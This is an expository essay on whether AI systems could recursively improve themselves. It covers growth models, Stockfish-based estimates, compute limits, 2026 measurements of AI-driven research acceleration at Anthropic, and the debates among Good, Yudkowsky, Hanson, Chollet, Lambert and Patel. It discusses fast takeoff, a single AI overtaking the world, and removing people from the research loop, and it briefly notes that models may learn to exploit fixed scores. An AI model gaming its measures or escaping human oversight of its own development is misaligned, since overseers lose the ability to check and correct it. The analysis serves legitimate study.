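Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good. They take 30 years at r = 0.7 and less than five years at r = 1.3. If the last column continued for ever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 64 months. No real program can improve without limit, so the equation must stop applying before then.

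### Slowing down without stopping

Software can keep improving without limit even when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, the software in the table would be about 40,000 times as good after a century and would still be improving. But such slow growth could easily look like a plateau on a graph of the last few years.

Progress has a ceiling only if A itself is bounded or if there is a limit to what a higher A can achieve. Hex has the second kind of limit, which is perfect play. Doubling the compute adds about 150 Elo, so software that uses compute twice as efficiently should gain about the same. A program rated −1,640 on the 9×9 board would then have about eleven doublings left before perfect play. At the pace in the table, these doublings would take 38 years if r = 0.7 and under five years if r = 1.3, but both programs would stop at the same strength.

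The assumption that R rises with A fails for narrow systems, because a Hex program that plays better is no better at writing Hex programs. Some other system, such as a coding agent, has to do the research, and if that agent never improves, R stays constant. Each doubling of A then takes 2^β times as long as the one before, or twice as long when β is 1. An automated engineer of fixed ability could therefore keep improving a game program without human help, but ever more slowly. For growth to speed up, the engineer has to improve as well.

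### The estimate from Stockfish

The best data on r come from the chess program Stockfish, because its developers record both their tests and their gains. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024. It converted each Elo gain into the increase in computer speed that would have produced the same gain. On this scale, about 99 Elo counts as one doubling of A. For R, it used the number of tests that Fishtest, the project's public testing system, completed each day.

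| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 | Twice as many tests raise the growth rate by 31% |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 | Each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 28% if testing stays the same |
| r = λ/β | 0.83 | 0.15 | Just below the threshold of 1 |

If research effort grew in proportion to A, these values would make each doubling take about 6% longer than the last, a much smaller slowdown than at r = 0.7 in the table. With constant effort, each doubling would take 39% longer than the last. The threshold of 1 is about 1.2 standard errors above the estimate, so the chess data can't rule out acceleration. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* therefore calls the result weak evidence against acceleration.

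Dividing Stockfish's 55% annual efficiency growth by the 23% annual growth in testing gives an r of 2.4, far above the fitted model's 0.83. But this method is valid only once A and R have settled into steady growth together. With an r of 0.83, a 23% annual rise in testing could sustain only about 19% annual growth in A. If the fitted model is right, Stockfish has been improving faster than its testing can support in the long run, and dividing the growth rates overestimates r because that pace is temporary.

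The estimate depends on tests being a good measure of research effort. Tests leave out work done elsewhere, such as the shogi research behind the neural network that made Stockfish much stronger in 2020. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, so causation may run in both directions. Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that testing affects progress at all (p = 0.004), but warn that a different model could overturn this result. The estimate of r will be too low if frequent draws have compressed the later Elo gains.

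### Estimates for other software

For four other kinds of software, the same researchers had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing papers on the subject. They began with possible values for r from 0.03 to 38 and used that single observation to narrow the range.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
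| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which search for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below it. That estimate has an especially weak basis, because its two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a study's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

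The figure for reinforcement learning doesn't quite fit the model either. It measures how little experience a program needs to learn a task, but the model requires a measure of how much research the software can do on a given computer. A program might learn from half as many games and still take just as long to choose a move. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess figure for these reasons, although it considers an r above 1 very plausible for software in general. The researchers estimated an r of only about 0.25 for productivity in the whole US economy.

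Language models are closer to the software that would do the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds an estimate for language models to the estimates for vision and reinforcement learning. The ranges include values above and below 1, and the article stresses that the available data are poor measures of both research effort and its results.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by the research organisation Forethought, starts from similar evidence and adjusts it for two effects. Limited computing power should lower r, while AI researchers that become smarter as well as more numerous should raise it. After both adjustments, r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Forethought estimates a probability of about 60% that progress will accelerate, at least at first. The adjustments rest partly on judgement, so this figure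 is an informed guess.

### Experiments need computers

The argument for rapid self-improvement usually assumes a fixed stock of hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) argues that once AI systems can do all AI research, software progress alone could accelerate. The main objection is that research also needs experiments, and better software doesn't create more processors to run them on.

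Fishtest, for example, takes tens of thousands of games to confirm a small gain. A thousand automated programmers would all have to share the volunteers' computers that run these games, so more patches would mostly lengthen the queue for testing.

One way to add this to the model is to split research effort into thinking, L, and computing power for experiments, C:

R = L^(1 − p) · C^p

The share p measures how much the experiments matter. If C stays fixed while L grows in proportion to A, R grows only as A^(1 − p), and growth speeds up only if r × (1 − p) is above 1. With a p of 0.4, chosen for illustration, r would have to exceed 1.67. The median for SAT solvers would meet that threshold, but those for computer vision and reinforcement learning would fall short. Forethought's median of 1.2 already allows for limited computing power, so multiplying it by 1 − p would count that limit twice.

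The formula may still overestimate progress, because it assumes that thinking can replace experiments without limit. If every idea needs at least one test of a fixed size, R can't exceed the number of tests the computers can run. Once R reaches that limit, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last, however good the automated researchers become.

Davidson and others reply that better researchers would get more out of each experiment. They could choose ideas more carefully, stop hopeless tests early and learn from smaller tests. Work on game programs gives some support for this. Jones predicted results on large Hex boards from results on small ones, and KataGo's design cut the compute needed to train a superhuman Go program about fiftyfold, which would let its developers run many more training experiments on the same machines.

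But small experiments can mislead. Some recipes for training language models did best early on but levelled off at the lowest performance, and very deep networks looked useless until researchers also changed the algorithm. It is still unclear how far skill can replace computing power once people or machines have run out of tests that need little of it. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which suggests that software progress may depend on new hardware. If so, past data overstate how productive research would be with the hardware fixed.

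The objection applies to software improving alone. In practice companies keep buying processors, and if C grows too, acceleration needs a lower r.

### Measurements at Anthropic in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research that outsiders could look for a speed-up directly. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge how much a model contributed.

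Claude's share of the work does not directly measure how much faster a project finishes. If the project's steps have to follow one another, Claude's 26% takes no time, and people do the other 74% at the same speed as before, the project finishes 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does.

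Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement, which matters most when experiments are expensive. The test used difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Researchers may choose worse than usual at such moments, so the result doesn't show how Claude would do over a whole project.

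The most thorough outside study came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

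METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
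| The same, under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The data on Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later rise and therefore the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

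METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

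Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, so the redactions don't suggest that it was forced to change them. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about how the evidence fits together.

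The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the statement expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The measurement is too imprecise to show whether the true figure was above or below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

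The results also concern well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress may have been slower in work with no clear score, such as choosing research problems.

### Why a speed-up does not reveal r

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR has so far seen no strong diminishing returns. But progress could be twice as fast as before whether r is above or below 1.

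If AI assistance raises research effort in a single step and β is 1, doubling the growth rate takes 2.7 times the effort at r = 0.7 and 1.7 times at r = 1.3. In both cases, a doubling of A that used to take 12 months now takes 6. If effort then rises in proportion to A, the next doubling takes 7.4 months at r = 0.7 and 4.9 months at r = 1.3. Because the initial speedup is the same in both cases, only the later doublings show whether the gains compound.

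Even if each doubling is faster than the last while people are handing their research over to AI, progress may not keep accelerating afterwards. Each task that AI takes over adds to research effort, on top of any gain from better software. Progress can therefore accelerate throughout the handover even with an r of 0.7, and begin to slow only when no tasks are left to hand over. Forethought expects full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and separately estimates whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

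METR's index adds another difficulty because it rises with training compute as well as with better software, and one point may not represent the same proportional improvement everywhere on the scale. The precision is also too low, since the two doubling times of 7.4 and 4.9 months differ by a factor of 1.5, while the ends of METR's 95% range differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

Estimating r would require measurements of software quality and research effort over several doublings, with the effect of new hardware separated out. Stockfish's developers have published a decade of such data for their chess program, but estimates of r from that data are still uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction.

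## The dispute over what game programs show about self-improvement

A Go program does no research on its own design, yet both sides of the argument over self-improvement have used Go programs as evidence. The argument itself is older than any strong Go program. The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing, gave it its best-known form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

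1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

I. J. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That also assumes each machine improves the next one by enough. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine's design skill, the next adds 5 and the one after that 2.5. If the pattern continued, the machines would keep improving, but their total gain would never exceed 20 points. An explosion needs gains that speed up, which in the growth model means an r above 1.

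An earlier version of the argument, in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), required only a machine "good enough" to put to work on designing a better one. Such a machine could be bad at law or poetry.

AlphaGo Zero meets neither condition. After 29 million games, its weights held a great deal of knowledge about Go, but that knowledge does not help with choosing a learning rate or writing a new search. The program also had no way to make such changes, and access to its own code would not have helped without knowledge of what to change. Eurisko came closer to Good's machine, since its rules could change other rules. A coding agent comes closer still, because its job is writing code, and modifying it also requires writing code.

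Whether a Go program improves quickly or levels off is therefore not evidence for or against Good's argument. The history of Go programs can still be relevant to narrower questions, such as how much human knowledge a machine needs.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about "foom", their word for a single AI system rapidly overtaking the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to depend on knowledge built up field by field, and on specialised components from many companies. After AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it in his own favour:

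1. If accumulated knowledge and specialised components are what hold back rapid gains, a simple program that uses neither should not overtake human experts in days.
2. AlphaGo Zero learned with one network and no human games, and overtook them in three days.
3. So these barriers are weaker than Hanson thought.

Yudkowsky also pointed to the two years in which Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than every professional. Most of his case for foom had rested on self-improvement, but this jump looked like foom without self-improvement.

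The two speeds have different causes, though. AlphaGo Zero's three days of learning happened in the inner loop, while DeepMind's researchers produced much of the two-year gain by redesigning the program. The two-year gain is evidence of how fast people can improve a narrow system once they find a better design.

Hanson replied that computer science had been producing simple tools with superhuman results for decades, such as those for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. Yet all these tools together were still far from covering the tasks in the world economy, and programmers solved most problems by combining them in complicated ways. He thought AlphaGo Zero, as one more such tool, gave little evidence about how complex a broad system has to be, and that existing broad systems, such as the human brain, were a better guide.

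Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted the jump either, so its strength as evidence depends on how likely each view made it. Suppose the two views start out equally likely, and Yudkowsky's gave such a program a 10% chance of appearing by 2017. If Hanson's view gave it 5%, the program's appearance raises the probability of Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 67%. If Hanson's gave it 9%, the probability rises only to 53%. Hanson in effect replied that the second case applies, because his prediction was about broad systems and allowed for surprises in games.

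Each man's argument also relied on an assumption that Go could not test. Yudkowsky assumed that the obstacles in Go resemble those in broader work, although Go has exact rules and a clear result, and a program can practice on as many games as its computers can play. He accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. Hanson assumed that broad ability requires many separate tools, so that no single tool could provide most of it.

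Language models have since given each side some support. One kind of network now handles a wide range of tasks, which counts against Hanson's view of architecture. But these models learned from human writing, and companies still pay for more human knowledge. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to write practice tasks and success criteria for AI agents. Discarding human knowledge has worked much better in board games than elsewhere.

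### Chollet on specialisation

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). One of Chollet's arguments runs:

1. Intelligence works only on particular problems, in a particular body, environment and culture.
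2. A machine that redesigns its own brain leaves all of those unchanged.
3. So it cannot raise its intelligence without limit, just as a factory cannot raise its output without limit by speeding up the conveyor belt.

| Chollet's example | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|
| A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days | People learn to drive cars and fly planes, and could learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console |
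| Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence | Children have nearly always had company, so evolution had no reason to build brains that manage without it; a designer could |
| People with exceptional IQs do not take over the world | Human brains are all close to one size and design, so the differences between people set no limit for machines |
| It takes a whole civilisation to build an AI, so one AI could not build a better one | Civilisation spent centuries on Go, and AlphaGo Zero passed it in three days |

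Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, and some methods can learn more of them than others. He contrasted this with coin flips in which every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the next flip is still 50–50, so no method can predict it better than chance.

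A method that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only one kind of biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession adapts to any bias. After M heads and N tails, it sets

probability of heads = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

so 150 heads and 75 tails give 151/227, or 67%. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles at one-third and misses the order, while a person soon predicts every flip. People are therefore more general learners than Laplace's rule in any world with patterns, even though neither beats chance across all possible worlds.

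The theorem therefore does not work as an argument about real machines. The comparison with AlphaGo Zero refutes the general rule that no single machine can surpass what a civilisation has achieved. But it is weaker support for Yudkowsky's further suggestion that an "AGI Zero", a general AI that teaches itself, might surpass human skill at reasoning and science in the same way. AlphaGo Zero could teach itself because the rules of Go determine who wins every game, and nobody has an equally reliable way to score reasoning.

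### Chollet on friction

In his other argument, Chollet accepts that self-improving systems exist, such as robots that build better robots, empires that use their military power to gain more of it, and investors who make money from the money they have made. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that improving one part of such a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is science, where he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He concludes that self-improving AI will also progress at a roughly constant pace.

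Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, but he blamed bureaucracy and the limits of human brains, which cannot copy knowledge from one another. He pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. He also guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up fiftyfold.

If thinking and experiments have to take turns, that guess of a fiftyfold speed-up can be right only if everything except thinking takes less than 2% of the original time. Yudkowsky expected the faster researchers to run smaller experiments, which helps only where small experiments predict the results of large ones.

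Some of the dispute over linear and exponential progress depends on the choice of scale. A chess program that gains 99 Elo every year improves linearly in Elo, but its efficiency doubles every year on the scale that Erdil and colleagues used for Stockfish, which is exponential growth. Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so the history that Chollet describes as progress at a constant pace could be exponential on another scale. It is more useful to compare the gains with the effort behind them, which neither man measured.

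### Lambert's lossy loop

By 2026, AI systems were doing some AI research, and the dispute had moved to how far this could go. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who has worked on training language models, accepts that models have become central to developing their successors. A fast takeoff, he argues, needs a loop that runs by itself, brings a bigger gain each time and loses no efficiency along the way. He expects friction to prevent this:

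- Agents do well at improving one number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert puts over 90% of the difficulty of post-training in the last 1–3% of performance.
- Extra agents tend to repeat one another. A researcher can use three or four agents well, but few people could find useful work for 300 or 400 every day.
- People will still decide which projects get expensive computers, though Lambert considers this a minor obstacle.

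Extra agents add little when they mostly repeat ideas that others have already found. Suppose a model can come up with 20 useful ideas, and each agent picks one at random. Ten agents would find about 8 different ideas and 100 would find nearly all 20, so another 900 would add almost nothing.

But friction by itself doesn't turn exponential growth into linear growth. If each round would make a system 50% better without friction, and friction removes a fifth of that gain, each round still makes it 40% better. After ten rounds, the system is 29 times as good instead of 58. Lambert's conclusion holds only if the losses grow from one round to the next. He expects them to grow as companies add agents and computing power, but gives no measurements of how fast.

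In September, Lambert (2026) kept to his view in *Where I stand on RSI*. He expects experiments to run ten times faster before long, while people get only slightly better at understanding the results. If experiments take 70% of a project's time, speeding them up tenfold makes the whole project 2.7 times as fast. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is as consistent with this view as with an accelerating loop. Lambert says he would reconsider if AI systems made foundational breakthroughs that required imagination.

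### Salvaggio's question about the "self"

The writer Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to when people set the goals and judge the results. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues along these lines:

1. An automated loop improves whatever its score measures, and that score stands in for a human judgement.
2. Recent models have improved most at tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code.
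3. Research also involves choosing questions, recognising dead ends and changing the score itself.
4. So progress on checkable tasks does not show that a model can direct its own improvement.

His main evidence is a 2026 study in which agents tried to answer the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the researchers who had submitted the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could handle the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going with approaches that had clearly failed. Researchers may favour their own way of answering a question, so some of the grades could be too harsh. Persisting with a failed approach is a fault by any standard, but later models may overcome it.

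Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. He argues that without new input, many copies of one model converge on the same ideas. AlphaGo Zero is a partial counterexample because it improved for 40 days without any outside games. The rules of Go supplied new information by giving every game a true result. KataGo's weakness against rings fits the comparison better, since both players in its self-play shared the same mistake.

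The answer to Salvaggio's question depends on what the "self" includes. If it includes a company's staff, AI companies have been improving themselves for years, much as Chollet said of civilisation. If it includes only the model, none of the systems described so far counts as self-improving, because people supplied the score, the tasks or the underlying model.

### The case that the loop will close

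Anthropic has published a detailed case that people may eventually drop out of the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) can be set out as follows:

1. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it.
2. AI systems are already good at this kind of work and are improving quickly.
3. Research judgement may be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire.
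4. So AI systems may come to design and train their own successors.

The evidence for the engineering claim is strong. In one test, Claude speeds up code that trains a small model. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the starting code was, but the comparison between models still holds.

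The evidence on judgement is much weaker. Claude's 64% score for choosing the next step in research comes from 129 moments that Anthropic selected because the researcher had taken a detour. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged both tests.

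Anthropic also argues that progress would keep compounding even if people always had to choose the research directions, since each person could steer much more work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits this because the part of a job that nobody speeds up caps the speed of the whole. If people do 5% of the original work and AI systems finish the rest instantly, research runs at most 20 times as fast. For the pace to keep rising, the human share must keep shrinking. This is already a problem at Anthropic, where staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, points to other obstacles, including shortages of data and compute.

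In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic adds that efficiency gains "stack". Two improvements that each cut the required compute to a quarter would together cut it to a sixteenth. Not all improvements combine this well. For example, several parts of the ScaleRL recipe probably corrected the same faults.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote its essay, gives a better than 60% chance that AI research and development with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). He asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and thinks that work of the Lego kind may be enough. AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and ten years later no more impressive machine insight had replaced that move as the standard example. In May Clark still saw this as a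 weak sign against his forecast.

That sign had become much less convincing by November. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an AI system had by then taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize each. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, expects the same skill to matter even more in AI research, because AI companies mostly want whatever makes training cheaper or models better, with or without a theory, while mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs. He expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

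Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, and one AI researcher he knows believes they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. The example shows that a major advance can come from combining known ideas. But the right combination is easier to spot in hindsight, and a machine would have to pick it out from many others that look just as promising.

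### Narrow skill, reliable scores and the human share

Much of this dispute is about whether designing AI is another narrow skill. Patel thinks systems with narrow ability in AI research could produce AI that is better at many things. Lambert thinks good research requires balancing many goals at once. Machines can probably learn AI design through reinforcement learning if it is a narrow skill, though their ability might then level off as it has in other narrow systems. A broad skill would be harder to train for, but a machine that mastered it would come much closer to the machine Good described.

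The agents' uneven results on PostTrainBench give Lambert's claim some support. Requiring one model to do well on all seven tests, instead of allowing a separate model for each, would check the claim more directly.

The two sides also disagree about whether research has a score that machines can safely optimize. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, objected that defining a measure nobody can game is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that good learning methods tend to help with many tasks, as the transformer did after its inventors built it for translation.

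Using many measures makes gaming harder, because a trick aimed at one of these scores should not raise several at once, as a general improvement should. But Lambert notes that better text prediction does not always make a model more useful. A system that trains against any fixed set of measures for long enough may also learn to exploit them, so somebody would have to keep supplying new tests.

Removing people from the process saves time if they only approve decisions that a machine would have made anyway, but it also removes information if they notice mistakes or supply knowledge that the machine lacks. Game programs provide examples of both cases. AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, while AlphaStar did far worse without them, and KataGo needed people to pick out positions before it could correct some of its mistakes.

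Anthropic's experiment on training a strong model with a weaker one's judgements gives only limited support to the idea that people merely slow research down. AI agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two researchers recovered 23% in about a week. This suggests that people were the slower part of the process, but people had also chosen the problem and the score, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A fairer test would run the same project with and without human guidance and compare the results after equal numbers of experiments rather than equal time. If people add only delay, the unguided agents should do just as well. Worse results would mean that people were contributing something that faster machines would not replace.
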